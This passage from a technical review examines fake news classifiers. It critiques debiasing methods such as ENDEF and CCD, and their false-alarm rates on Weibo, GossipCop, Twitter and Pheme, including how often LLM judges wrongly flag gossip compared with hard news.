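A perfect classifier catches every fake even at a false-alarm rate of zero, so A is 0.1 and the score is 1. A classifier that guesses at random has a recall equal to its false-alarm rate, so A is the area of a triangle, ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, and the score is 0.5.

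On the Weibo test set, BERT had an AUC of 0.875 but a standardised partial AUC of 0.710. The lower figure corresponds to a partial area A of about 0.045, so BERT caught on average 45% of fakes over the range of false-alarm rates from 0% to 10%. BERT looks much worse by this measure, which is more useful to a platform than the full AUC.

The measure's limit on false alarms is still generous, since a rate of 10% produced the 3,098 wrongly flagged posts above. The measure is also based on cut-offs applied to the test data, whereas a platform has to choose its cut-off using older news. If the tone of the news then changes, the false-alarm rate can rise far above the level the platform chose. LLaMA's rate rose from 20% to 54% when genuine articles became negative in tone, even though its decision rule stayed the same.

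### Who bears the false alarms

The average rate of false flags can also hide large differences between subjects. A classifier may flag very little genuine news overall but still flag every true story about one frequent target of hoaxes.

In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) looked for this kind of inequality in GossipCop. Lai sorted genuine articles into entertainment gossip, such as a couple's holiday, and hard news, such as the toxicology report on the musician Prince. Four language models current in early 2026 then judged each article from its text alone.

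| Model | False-alarm rate, 1,421 gossip articles | False-alarm rate, 379 hard news articles |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The gaps for DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 are too large to be due to chance. The two models also flagged 135 of the same gossip articles, compared with about 52 if their errors had been unrelated, so some true stories are at risk of being flagged by more than one system.

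The labels may explain some of the gap. No one checked the E! Online stories in GossipCop, and a story about a celebrity's private life is more likely to be wrong than a report of a court hearing. The low false alarm rates for Claude and Gemini are also hard to interpret without knowing the share of fakes they caught, because a model that called everything real would have no false alarms. Lai measured that share only for DeepSeek, which caught about half of the fake gossip articles.

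Lai then tested whether the style of gossip caused the false flags by having DeepSeek rewrite 50 genuine gossip articles as hard news. DeepSeek flagged five articles as fake before the rewrite and five after, though not all the same ones. GPT-5.2 flagged 11 before and 16 after. The rewrites were about 40% shorter and lost many of the names, so they may have looked less credible because they had less detail. The test therefore provides little evidence that style is the main cause, but doesn't rule it out.

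The models' explanations suggest that an article's subject matters too. Lai classified 85 false alarms from DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 by the explanation given with each verdict. In 34% of cases the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, in 25% it treated entertainment journalism as inherently unreliable, and in 7% it did both. The remaining 34% fitted neither pattern. These shares are only suggestive, because one person did the classification and a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its verdict.

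Telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism reversed 77 of 155 false alarms without lowering the share of fakes it caught. This probably overstates the benefit, because some of those verdicts might have changed anyway. When Lai had earlier repeated the original instructions word for word, DeepSeek changed its verdict on 94 of 249 false alarms. Giving GPT-5.2 the same role reversed only three of its 33 false alarms and introduced seven new ones.

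Genuine news on topics missing from the training data is also at risk of being flagged. Su, Cardie and Nakov trained five classifiers on human-written celebrity news and tested them on 97 genuine articles about politics. Compared with celebrity news, the false-alarm rate rose by 52 percentage points for RoBERTa, 40 for BERT and 30 for DeBERTa, but only seven for ELECTRA and five for ALBERT. The bias against machine-written text could also cause classifiers to flag accurate reports that newsrooms drafted or edited with language models.

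There is much less evidence about particular outlets or people. In *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout*, Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami (2025) warn that false alarms can suppress minority or dissenting views, and give the hypothetical example of a system that is over 95% accurate but biased against non-Western media. Their warning and example are reasons to look for such harm, but they do not measure it. Measuring it would require false-alarm rates for each outlet, region and frequently named person. Each group would need enough genuine articles, because a classifier that flags 5% of an outlet's true stories would flag none in about a third of 20-story samples.

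Aïmeur and colleagues also argue that anyone who runs a classifier has obligations to the news organisations whose articles it classifies, and suggest publishing an explanation for each decision. For the report of the stabbing, an accurate explanation would list "stabbed" and "horrific" as the reasons for the flag. The newspaper could then point out that neither word indicates whether the attack took place, and send the police statement as evidence.

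## Subtracting what the names alone predict

Masking names also removes whatever they add to a claim's meaning. ENDEF (entity debiasing framework) keeps the names in the text. Zhu and colleagues train a second model that receives only the names, combine its output with the classifier's during training, and discard it when the classifier goes into use. The second model is meant to capture the names' past association with each label, so that the classifier learns less of that association.

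### Two models in training, one in use

ENDEF works as follows:

1. A name-recognition program lists the names in a news item.
2. The entity-only model receives this list and returns a logit, r_E.
3. The text model, which can be any ordinary fake news classifier, receives the whole text, including the names, and returns its own logit, r_P.
4. A weighted sum of the two gives the probability that the item is fake: p = sigmoid(0.8 r_P + 0.2 r_E).
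5. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss of p plus 0.2 times the cross-entropy loss of sigmoid(r_E). The extra loss makes the entity-only model predict the label by itself.
6. In use, the entity-only model is gone, and the probability is simply sigmoid(r_P).

Zhu and colleagues settled on the weight of 0.8 after trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Suppose the text of a fake post gets a logit of 0.4, but its names appeared mostly in real posts and get a logit of −2. The combined logit is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.08, a 48% chance of fake, so the post would pass as real. The text logit alone gives 60%, so the classifier flags the post. Using the text logit alone can also prevent a false alarm. If a genuine report about Marlow, the invented politician, has a text logit of −0.4 and a name logit of 2, dropping the name logit lowers the probability of fake from 52% to 40%.

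These examples make ENDEF look better than it should, because they compare it with the combined score, which nobody would use in practice. The fair comparison is with a classifier trained without the entity-only model, and the result depends on what the text model learns.

### Total and direct effects

Zhu and colleagues justify dropping the entity-only model with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs directly from the names to the label and represents judging a news item by whom it mentions. A second path runs from the names to the item's content and then to the label, and represents the part the names play in what the item says.

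Causal inference has standard terms for separating such paths, which *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) sets out in a study of misinformation that combines text and images. Let e be the names in an item and e* a reference value, such as no names at all. Let P(e) be the content that goes with names e, and Y the resulting score. Then

total effect = Y(e, P(e)) − Y(e*, P(e*))

natural direct effect = Y(e, P(e*)) − Y(e*, P(e*))

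The total effect is the change in the score when the names change and the content changes with them. The natural direct effect is the change in the score when the names change but the content stays as it would have been without them. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect leaves the total indirect effect, the part that passes through the content.

In the example of the fake post, if both models return 0 for the reference value, the total effect is −0.08 and the direct effect is 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. The indirect effect is the difference between them, 0.32. ENDEF uses the text logit of 0.4, which is 0.32 divided by the weight of 0.8, rather than calculating this difference. Both numbers have the same sign, so they give the same label at a cut-off of 50%, although the probabilities differ slightly (58% and 60%).

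### What the text model learns about names

In ordinary training, a fake item with a logit of 0.4 pushes that logit up with a force of 0.40, the gap between its label and its predicted probability. Its names make no difference to this. Under ENDEF, the slope of the main loss with respect to the text logit is

0.8 × (p − y)

where p now comes from the combined logit and y is the label. The push therefore depends on how well the names already predict the label.

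| Name logit | Combined logit | Probability of fake | Push on the text logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (names point to fake) | 0.72 | 67% | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 58% | 0.34 |
| −2 (names point to real) | −0.08 | 48% | 0.42 |

A fake item whose names suggest it is real has about 1.6 times as much influence on the text model's training as one whose names suggest it is fake. The text model thus learns more from items whose labels the names do not predict, where it has to use other clues.

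This is the main argument for ENDEF, but it concerns how fast the text model learns, not where it ends up. Let A be the logit that best fits the training labels given the whole text, and N the best one given only the names. The extra loss is lowest when r_E = N, and the main loss is lowest when 0.8 r_P + 0.2 r_E = A. If training achieves both, then

0.8 r_P = A − 0.2 N

so dropping the entity-only model removes only a fifth of what the names alone predict. In the first Marlow example, the name was the only clue, and both A and N were 2.2. The text logit is then (2.2 − 0.44) / 0.8 = 2.2, exactly what ordinary training produces. The text model has learned the shortcut in full.

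ENDEF does better when the text contains other clues, since these gain weight relative to the name, but it still changes only close decisions. With a name logit of 2.2, it changes a verdict from fake to real only if A is between 0 and 0.44, where an ordinary classifier would have given a 50% to 61% probability of fake.

Real training stops well before this ideal point, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller. For example, if the entity-only model memorises names that occur only once or twice, its logits for those items become extreme and leave the text model little to learn from them. A weight below 0.8 would remove more of the names' contribution. The search may have favoured 0.8 because names were still of some use as evidence in 2018, when half of the ten names in the Weibo counts leaned toward the same label as before.

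### Results on later news

Zhu and colleagues added ENDEF to five text classifiers, trained them on items up to 2017 and tested them on items from 2018. BiGRU processes the words in both directions. EANN is usually trained not to use features that reveal an item's event, but this version is trained not to use those that reveal its year. MDFEND combines several small expert networks, weighted here by year. BERT-Emo adds measures of the text's emotion to BERT. The table gives macro F1, averaged over ten runs.

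| Classifier | Weibo | Weibo, with ENDEF | GossipCop | GossipCop, with ENDEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 0.7172 | 0.7318 | 0.7730 | 0.7842 |
| EANN | 0.7162 | 0.7370 | 0.7926 | 0.7937 |
| BERT | 0.7601 | 0.7714 | 0.7873 | 0.7969 |
| MDFEND | 0.7051 | 0.7313 | 0.7905 | 0.7970 |
| BERT-Emo | 0.7586 | 0.7731 | 0.7912 | 0.8010 |

All ten scores rose, and every gain except EANN's on GossipCop was statistically significant. The average gain was 1.7 points on Weibo and 0.8 on GossipCop.

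Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on GossipCop to its longer articles, which contain more clues besides names, but the classifiers received only the first 170 tokens of each article. The gain may also be smaller because phrases specific to E! Online, the source of GossipCop's real stories, already distinguish real stories from fake ones well without names.

The accuracy and F1 scores for Weibo are enough to estimate whether false alarms fell, which macro F1 alone does not show. The test set has 754 fake posts and 2,957 genuine ones.

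| Classifier | Fakes caught | Fakes caught, with ENDEF | Genuine posts flagged | Genuine posts flagged, with ENDEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 398 | 423 | 307 | 305 |
| EANN | 400 | 430 | 315 | 301 |
| BERT | 453 | 464 | 266 | 249 |
| MDFEND | 519 | 519 | 587 | 486 |
| BERT-Emo | 464 | 455 | 289 | 227 |

With ENDEF, BERT's false-alarm rate fell from about 9.0% to 8.4%, and it caught 11 more fakes. ENDEF's largest benefit for MDFEND and BERT-Emo was fewer false alarms. On GossipCop, by the same estimate, BERT's false-alarm rate stayed near 9%, and the gain came from catching about 16 more fakes.

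The estimates suggest that BERT-Emo caught slightly fewer fakes with ENDEF, and improved because it flagged about 60 fewer genuine posts. Zhu and colleagues conclude instead that ENDEF helped it detect fakes more accurately, citing a rise in its average score for fake Weibo posts from 0.49 to 0.58. This rise is not enough to establish that, because the scores of genuine posts may have risen too.

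Zhu and colleagues also tested the classifiers on the ten months of live 2021 posts described earlier. For business reasons, they published only relative changes.

| Classifier | Macro F1 | Accuracy | F1, fake class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | +2.56% | +2.02% | +6.45% |
| EANN | +0.57% | −0.77% | +3.26% |
| BERT | +0.60% | +0.57% | +1.12% |
| MDFEND | +2.57% | +2.02% | +5.50% |
| BERT-Emo | +0.68% | +0.78% | +2.44% |

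EANN made more mistakes overall with ENDEF, yet its F1 score for the fake class rose. This can happen only if it caught more fakes and also flagged more genuine posts. ENDEF therefore increased false alarms for one of the five classifiers, in the setting where false alarms matter most. BERT's relative gain in macro F1 was less than half the 1.5% it achieved on the Weibo test set. The platform adopted BERT-Emo with ENDEF, which performed best.

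### Does the entity-only model deserve the credit?

The text model still receives every name when it is in use, and nothing prevents it from relying on them. A word-swap test would measure how much it relies on them, but Zhu and colleagues did not run one. They present two fake posts for which the text model was more confident than ordinary BERT-Emo, but two examples are too few to show a general change.

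During training, ENDEF also randomly deletes or masks words in some items and names in others, each with a probability of 10%. This could reduce reliance on names by itself, and so could explain the gains. Murayama and colleagues also improved accuracy on later claims by deleting or replacing names, without using an entity-only model.

Zhu and colleagues do not report results for random masking alone. Their search for the best weight included 1.0, which gives the entity-only model no influence on the text model, but they did not publish the score for that setting. That score would have separated the effects of the two techniques.

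Two papers have since tested ENDEF with BERT on later news. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2025) reran it on the same Weibo and GossipCop splits. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, used Weibo21 and a smaller version of GossipCop. Several of them also worked on ENDEF, so their test is not fully independent.

| Test | BERT | BERT with ENDEF | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
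| Weibo, Zhu and colleagues | 0.760 | 0.771 | 1.1 |
| Weibo, *Variety Is the Spice of Life* | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.4 |
| Weibo21, Hu and colleagues | 0.753 | 0.765 | 1.2 |
| GossipCop, Zhu and colleagues | 0.787 | 0.797 | 1.0 |
| GossipCop, *Variety Is the Spice of Life* | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.7 |
| GossipCop, Hu and colleagues | 0.765 | 0.768 | 0.3 |

All the gains are positive, but none is much more than a point. In the Weibo rerun, the gain was within the variation between the five runs, and the standardised partial AUC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%, fell from 0.707 to 0.703. Hu and colleagues' gain on GossipCop amounts to about four more correct labels among 1,258 articles.

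On political claims from PolitiFact, *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025) reports macro F1 scores of 0.604 for BERT, 0.625 for BERT-Emo and 0.619 for ENDEF, but does not specify which classifier ENDEF was added to. Its GossipCop score for ENDEF is identical to the one Zhu and colleagues published for BERT-Emo with ENDEF. If the PolitiFact test also used BERT-Emo, ENDEF slightly lowered the score.

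None of these comparisons separates the effect of the entity-only model from that of the random masking. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closest to such a test in *MSynFD*, where they applied the same idea to keywords. They argue that emotional words such as "shock" mislead classifiers as names do, so their second model receives the words that a keyword program selects. Their main classifier, also called MSynFD, relies mostly on the grammatical links between words, and they trained it with and without the keyword model.

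| Version of MSynFD | Weibo, accuracy | Weibo, macro F1 | GossipCop, accuracy | GossipCop, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the keyword model | 0.8758 | 0.7938 | 0.8661 | 0.8121 |
| With the keyword model | 0.8787 | 0.7889 | 0.8699 | 0.8164 |

The keyword model raised macro F1 by 0.4 points on GossipCop and lowered it by 0.5 on Weibo. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Weibo posts are so short that a classifier needs the information in the keywords. The differences in accuracy amount to about nine GossipCop articles and 11 Weibo posts, so the keyword model may have had no real effect on either dataset.

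This is only indirect evidence about ENDEF. MSynFD combines probabilities instead of logits, and its published formula gives the keyword model nine tenths of the weight, rather than the fifth that ENDEF gives its second model. The keyword program also missed some important words, including the name "Russell Crowe" in one misjudged article, and the second model cannot account for the influence of a word it never receives. Still, if ENDEF's gains came mainly from training with a second model, one would expect a clearer benefit here.

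### How much depends on the causal graph

ENDEF can improve a classifier even if the causal graph is wrong, but the claim that it removes the direct effect of names holds only if the graph is right. An ordinary classifier doesn't process names separately from the rest of the text. Zhu and colleagues add the entity-only model to do this, so the effect they remove is that model's contribution to the combined score. As the Marlow example shows, that contribution may differ from the influence of names inside the text model.

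The causal graph's arrow from names to label is also doubtful as a description of what makes posts fake. All 53 Weibo posts naming McDonald's in 2018 were fake, perhaps because people kept reposting the same hoax. If so, the hoax explains both the name and the label, and the name has no direct effect on whether a post is true. The entity-only model would learn the same association under either graph, so its predictions can't be used to tell which graph is correct.

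Another difficulty is that the direct effect involves an item's content as it would have been without its names. Nobody has such a text for "Marlow opened a hospital", and ENDEF does not construct one. Zhu and colleagues want to keep the indirect effect because names matter to what a report claims. But if the text model has learned to rate any story about Marlow as more likely to be fake, that bias is also part of the indirect effect, so ENDEF does not remove it.

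The graph also determines what counts as bias. Zhu and colleagues class emotion and writing style among the clues that generalise better than names, so ENDEF does not correct for emotion bias. Its scores fall when a language model rewrites the news in an emotional tone, as a later section describes.

### Bias-only models in other language tasks

ENDEF is a form of ensemble debiasing, in which a model given only the suspected shortcut influences how the main model trains. A common version, product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result. For a two-way label, this is the same as adding their logits at full weight. In the notation above, the main model then learns A − N instead of A − 0.2N. If Marlow's name is the only clue, the main model's logit is 0, so the name doesn't affect its prediction.

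Removing more of the shortcut makes the method more sensitive to errors in the bias-only model. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* proves that debiasing can suffer if this model's uncertainty estimates are inaccurate, and finds that they often are in existing bias-only models. Suppose the bias-only model gives Marlow's name a logit of 4.4 instead of 2.2. With product of experts, the main model learns 2.2 − 4.4 = −2.2, so the name becomes a strong sign of real news. The same error affects ENDEF less because of its low weight on the bias-only model, lowering the text logit only from 2.2 to 1.65. The calibration paper proposes correcting the bias-only model's probabilities before using them.

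Other methods subtract the effect of the shortcut explicitly, when they make a prediction. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) does this for toxic language detection, where classifiers associate certain words with abuse whatever the context. It estimates the direct effect of those words on the score and subtracts it, but keeps the effect that passes through the surrounding text. ENDEF separates direct and indirect effects in the same way.

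For rumours, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving to the Future*, subtract what the event alone predicts. In Twitter15, as with the tweets about Paul Walker's death, recognising the event can be enough to predict the label. Their system, FADE, has a main predictor that uses the posts and the pattern of replies. A separately trained event-only predictor receives the average representation of all the items about an event. The final output is

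main output − β × event-only output

where β sets how much to remove.

On events absent from training, FADE was 71.8% accurate on Twitter15 and 77.7% on Twitter16, compared with 59.4% and 71.3% for the next-best methods. On Pheme it reached 60%, about 12 points above the next best, although always guessing the larger class would be 63% accurate on the whole dataset. FADE also trains on artificially altered examples, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues did not test it without the subtraction, so the source of its gains is as unclear as ENDEF's. When only one item about a new event exists, the event average is that item, and the subtraction may remove useful evidence along with the bias.

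Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) developed CF-FEND for the kind of classifier that Kelk and colleagues studied, which receives a claim and search results but may not compare them. CF-FEND trains the classifier in the usual way, then makes two predictions for each item, one with the real evidence and one with altered evidence (*Bias Mitigation for Evidence-aware Fake News Detection by Causal Intervention*, 2022). The second prediction represents what the classifier would predict without properly comparing the claim with the evidence, and CF-FEND subtracts it from the first. *Causal-GATNet* uses a similar subtraction, but blocks the pieces of evidence that introduce bias.

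A later study by some of the same researchers, *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing*, tested CF-FEND's subtraction on four classifiers, using new topics and a different fact-checking site. Macro F1 rose in 14 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 0.9 points across all 16. A method based on product of experts, which gives less weight in training to items that a bias-only model classifies easily, gained 1.4 points. According to the study, the subtraction may sometimes remove too much, which would explain the two losses. On claims from the other site, the classifiers scored 0.49 to 0.56 without debiasing and 0.51 to 0.56 with the subtraction, both close to guessing.

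## Adjusting for emotional words as a confounder

ENDEF removes part of what names predict by themselves but does not address emotional words. For those, some researchers have borrowed a statistical method for cases where a common cause, or confounder, links two things. The method compares items that share the same value of the confounder, then averages the comparisons.

### How adjustment works

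In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 posts, 400 are from the week of an earthquake and 600 are from quieter weeks. Hoaxers post more after the earthquake, so half of that week's posts are fake, compared with a tenth of the others. People also write "terrifying" more often that week, in both true and fake posts.

| Period | Posts with "terrifying" | Fake among them | Posts without it | Fake among them |
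|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake week | 200 | 100 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Quieter weeks | 60 | 6 (10%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| All | 260 | 106 (41%) | 740 | 154 (21%) |

Over the whole collection, posts with "terrifying" are fake about twice as often as posts without it. A classifier would learn to use that difference, although within each period the two groups are fake equally often. To adjust for the period, a statistician weights the fake share among posts with the word in each period by that period's share of all posts, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26. Posts without the word also get 0.26, so the apparent effect of the word disappears.

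In general, let T be the text feature, Y the label and u a value of the confounder U. The ordinary probability of a label is

P(Y | T) = Σ P(Y | T, u) × P(u | T)

where the sum runs over all values of u. The bias enters through P(u | T). Earthquake week supplies 77% of the posts with "terrifying" but only 40% of all posts.

Now suppose an experimenter sets T, for example by inserting the word into posts chosen at random. Statisticians write this as do(T). The word then gives no information about the week, so P(u | do(T)) is simply P(u). If the inserted word has the same relation to the label within each week as a naturally occurring one, then

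P(Y | do(T)) = Σ P(Y | T, u) × P(u)

This is called backdoor adjustment, because it closes the "back door" path from T through U to Y.

The formula holds only under the conditions set out in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025). U must block every back-door path between T and Y, and it must not include anything that T affects. Researchers also have to be able to measure U. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) has an example where this is easy. It estimates how sentiment on Twitter affects government policy and adjusts for case numbers, which may influence both and can be measured without reading the tweets.

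### Matching articles that differ in one word

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalizability of Fake News Detection Methods using Propensity Score Matching*, used a related method to choose which words to give a classifier. They treated each word like a medical treatment and each article like a patient who did or did not receive it.

For each word, a statistical model estimates every article's propensity score, which is the probability that the article contains the word, given its other words. An article about a Senate campaign would have a high score for "Trump" whether or not it mentions him. The program then pairs each article containing the word with one that lacks it but has a similar score. The two articles are likely to cover similar subjects, so a difference in their labels is less likely to be due to subject.

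Finally, the program ranks the words by

X² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

This score has the form of McNemar's test, a standard test for matched pairs. In that test, b is the number of pairs in which only the article with the word is fake, and c is the number in which only the article without it is fake. With b = 30 and c = 10, the score is 10, which would be strong evidence of a link. With b = 21 and c = 19, it is 0.1. Ni and colleagues describe their two counts too briefly to show whether they counted pairs in exactly this way.

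They tested the method on PolitiFact and GossipCop, using equal numbers of real and fake articles. For comparison, they also chose words by document frequency, the number of articles in which a word appears. The table shows the AUC of a simple classifier trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

| Training data | Test data | Words chosen by frequency | Words chosen by matching |
|---|---|---|---|
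| PolitiFact | GossipCop | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GossipCop | PolitiFact | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Matching helped in both directions, especially when the classifier used only a small share of the words. The top five PolitiFact words by frequency were "trump", "obama", "senator", "donald" and "action". Matching replaced them with "makes", "leaves", "confirmed", "nightmare" and "inside".

Document frequency is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores the labels, and almost any method that used them would have an advantage in choosing words. To isolate the benefit of matching, Ni and colleagues would have needed to compare it with an ordinary chi-square ranking on unmatched articles. The new words also resemble the vocabulary of celebrity headlines, which may be why they worked on GossipCop. They might do less well on health or war news.

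Matching is also difficult with text. Nearly every PolitiFact article that contains "Donald" probably contains "Trump" too, so a good partner without the name will be hard to find. Ni and colleagues also acknowledge that matching corrects only for variables in the data. The data don't include the outlet, except to the extent that an article's other words reveal it.

The emotional word "nightmare" survived because this method tests each word while holding the rest of the article roughly constant. Chen and colleagues instead treat emotional words as the confounder and try to hold them constant while judging the rest of the text.

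### Averaging over kinds of word

The system that Chen and colleagues built, CCD, is an addition to classifiers that use both text and images. It produces three scores, one from the text (Y_t), one from the image (Y_i) and one from the two combined (Y_c), and adds them:

score = Y_c + tanh(Y_t) + tanh(Y_i)

The tanh function keeps the text and image scores between −1 and 1. The adjustment for emotional words affects only Y_t.

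In CCD's causal graph, arrows run from U, the text's "psycholinguistic" features, to both the text and the label. Chen and colleagues use the same 18 LIWC categories for U that they counted in the Twitter dataset. Only five of these categories are emotions. Each category is represented by a vector of four numbers in a fixed dictionary, and P(u) is the category's overall frequency.

For each category, a small network combines the text vector t with the category vector u:

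g(t, u) = W_t t + W_u h(u)

W_t and W_u are learned weights, and h transforms the category vector. By the adjustment formula, the program should apply the sigmoid function to g for each category and then average the 18 probabilities. CCD averages first and applies the sigmoid once:

Σ P(u) × sigmoid(g(t, u)) ≈ sigmoid(Σ P(u) × g(t, u))

This approximation is good when the categories give similar logits. For two equally common categories with logits of 1.2 and 0.8, both sides come to 0.73. If the logits are 3 and −1, the left side is 0.61 and the right side is still 0.73. Chen and colleagues justify the approximation by the amount of computation the exact average requires, but with only 18 categories that amount would be small.

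The last component is attention, a way of weighting some inputs more than others. CCD compares the text vector with each category vector and gives more weight to the categories that match it best. If a(t, u) is that weight, the average of h becomes

Σ a(t, u) × u × P(u)

### What the average does to a score

Without the attention weights, this average would be the same for every text. It would add a constant to the logit and correct nothing, because g adds the text's contribution to the category's contribution.

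Suppose the text part of a tweet's logit is 1.5, of which 1.0 comes from the word "terrifying". If the dictionary adds 0.2 to every tweet's logit, the logit is 1.7 with the word and 0.7 without it, so the word still contributes 1.0.

With attention, the added amount can vary between tweets. If it is −0.6 for tweets that match the anxiety category and 0.2 for others, the logits are 0.9 and 0.7, so the word's influence almost vanishes. But if it is +0.9 for anxious tweets, the logits are 2.4 and 0.7, and the word matters more than before. The result depends on which amounts better predict the training labels. If "terrifying" is more common in fake training items, there is no particular reason to expect training to produce the first outcome.

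The attention weights also bring back the dependence on the text that the adjustment should remove. The derivation replaces P(u | T) with P(u), which does not vary with the text, but CCD then multiplies P(u) by a weight that does. The text vector t also still contains all the emotional words.

CCD also subtracts the score the image would produce alone, just as other systems subtract a direct effect. Because the three scores are added, tanh(Y_i) cancels out, leaving Y_c + tanh(Y_t) minus a constant. The constant shifts every score by the same amount, which could change how many items the classifier flags.

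### Accuracy and false alarms

Chen and colleagues added CCD to three classifiers, which differ mainly in how they combine words and images. The false-alarm rates in the table are one minus the published recall for real news.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy with CCD | False-alarm rate | False-alarm rate with CCD | Fakes caught | Fakes caught with CCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
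| Twitter | SpotFake+ | 0.795 | 0.856 | 13.6% | 14.0% | 60.7% | 84.9% |
| Twitter | MCAN | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.4% | 6.1% | 40.1% | 59.5% |
| Twitter | HMCAN | 0.831 | 0.874 | 1.2% | 8.6% | 51.4% | 79.2% |
| Pheme | SpotFake+ | 0.815 | 0.823 | 7.9% | 8.5% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| Pheme | MCAN | 0.834 | 0.839 | 9.4% | 11.8% | 63.9% | 72.1% |
| Pheme | HMCAN | 0.848 | 0.859 | 9.2% | 7.9% | 70.5% | 68.9% |

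Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, but false alarms also rose in five of them. On Twitter, HMCAN's recall for real news fell from 0.988 to 0.914, so it would flag 86 of every 1,000 genuine tweets as fake instead of 12.

The gain in accuracy came from catching many more fakes, which outweighed the added false alarms because a third of the test items are fake. It would not be a good exchange on a platform where few posts are. If 2.4% of posts were fake, as in the live posts of Zhu and colleagues, adding CCD would lower HMCAN's precision from about 52% to 19% at the same detection and false alarm rates. Lowering the original HMCAN's cut-off would also have caught more fakes and raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues do not report AUC, so it is unclear how much better CCD is than a lower cut-off.

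Two of the comparisons may use different test items with and without CCD. Accuracy is the average of the recall for fake and real items, weighted by their shares of the test set, so those shares can be calculated from the published scores. For SpotFake+ on Twitter, the calculated share of fake items is 27% without CCD and 33% with it. For HMCAN on Pheme, it is 30% without CCD and 27% with it. These two comparisons also have the largest gain in accuracy on their respective datasets.

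### Which class is which?

The 7,898 tweets that Chen and colleagues list as real for Twitter must be the fake ones, because the original collection has only 6,225 real tweets. Boididou, Andreadou and colleagues (2015), in *Verifying Multimedia Use at MediaEval 2015*, count 5,008 in the training set and 1,217 in the test set.

They also swapped the Pheme counts, as the event totals in *PHEME dataset of rumours and non-rumours* (Zubiaga, Wong Sak Hoi and colleagues, 2016) confirm.

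If the columns of results were also swapped, the conclusion about false alarms would be wrong. The columns for Pheme do not appear to be swapped, because the scores imply that about 27% of the test items were fake, which is much closer to the 34% of items that are rumours than to the 66% that are not.

The Twitter columns are less certain. The scores imply that about 33% of the test items were fake. In *Rumor Classification through a Multimodal Fusion Framework and Ensemble Learning*, Azri, Favre and colleagues (2023) removed tweets without text or images, which left a test set that was 37% fake. CCD needs images, so this is probably the right comparison, and it suggests the columns are correct. But the full test set, including tweets with videos, is 68% fake. If Chen and colleagues used that version and swapped the columns, HMCAN's false-alarm rate actually fell from 49% to 21%.

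"Fake" also has an unusual meaning in each dataset. In the Twitter data, it means the attached picture or video does not show the event the tweet describes. In Pheme, it means only that the item was a rumour. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) published the verdicts on those rumours, and *ISBC* (2026) gives the same totals for the five events in CCD's data.

| Verdict | Rumours | Share |
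|---|---|---|
| True | 1,008 | 51% |
| Unverified | 571 | 29% |
| False | 393 | 20% |

About half of the items that CCD should label fake are therefore true. MCAN caught 72.1% of the "fakes" on Pheme instead of 63.9%, but many of the additional catches were probably accurate reports. Emotional words would not have separated these from false reports. *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (2017), a competition that used rumours of this kind, gives as examples a true report that the hostage-taker in a supermarket siege had been killed and an excited but false tweet that Prince might perform in Toronto.

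### How much comes from the text adjustment?

Chen and colleagues also tested HMCAN with only one of CCD's two corrections at a time. The table gives accuracy.

| Version of HMCAN | Twitter | Pheme |
|---|---|---|
| Without CCD | 0.831 | 0.848 |
| CCD without the text adjustment | 0.842 | 0.852 |
| CCD without the image subtraction | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| Full CCD | 0.874 | 0.859 |

Removing the text adjustment lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on Twitter and 0.7 on Pheme. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that CCD eliminates the bias from psycholinguistic words. But the adjustment also adds a dictionary and an attention layer to the classifier, which could raise accuracy for other reasons. Replacing the 18 LIWC categories with 18 arbitrary groups of words could test this. If accuracy stayed at 0.874, the gain would not be due to emotion.

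The choice of formula for combining the three scores had a much larger effect. Accuracy on Pheme ranged from 0.695 to 0.859 across the four formulas tested. The table gives only accuracy for the partial versions, so it does not show which of the two corrections increased false alarms.

### Are emotional words a common cause?

The earthquake in the invented example happened before anyone wrote about it, and the date of a post is recorded separately from its words. But emotional words are part of the text, so each text has only one possible value of u. The formula still requires P(Y | T, u) for every u, including values that no data could supply, such as the probability that "A man murdered his neighbour" is fake if that same sentence contained no violent word.

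If U is instead a count of words in the finished text, the text determines U, so adjusting for U breaks the rule against adjusting for something that T affects. *Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2024) avoids this problem by adjusting for a text's domain (roughly, its subject area), which can influence both its wording and its sentiment.

The categories also overlap, so they are not separate values of one variable. A single tweet can contain anger, slang and certainty, but the formula assigns each item one value of u.

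The arrow from U to the label is also doubtful, because deleting an emotional word usually leaves a report's claims unchanged. Emotional wording could affect the label indirectly, if people are more likely to report and check alarming posts, but Chen and colleagues do not examine this.

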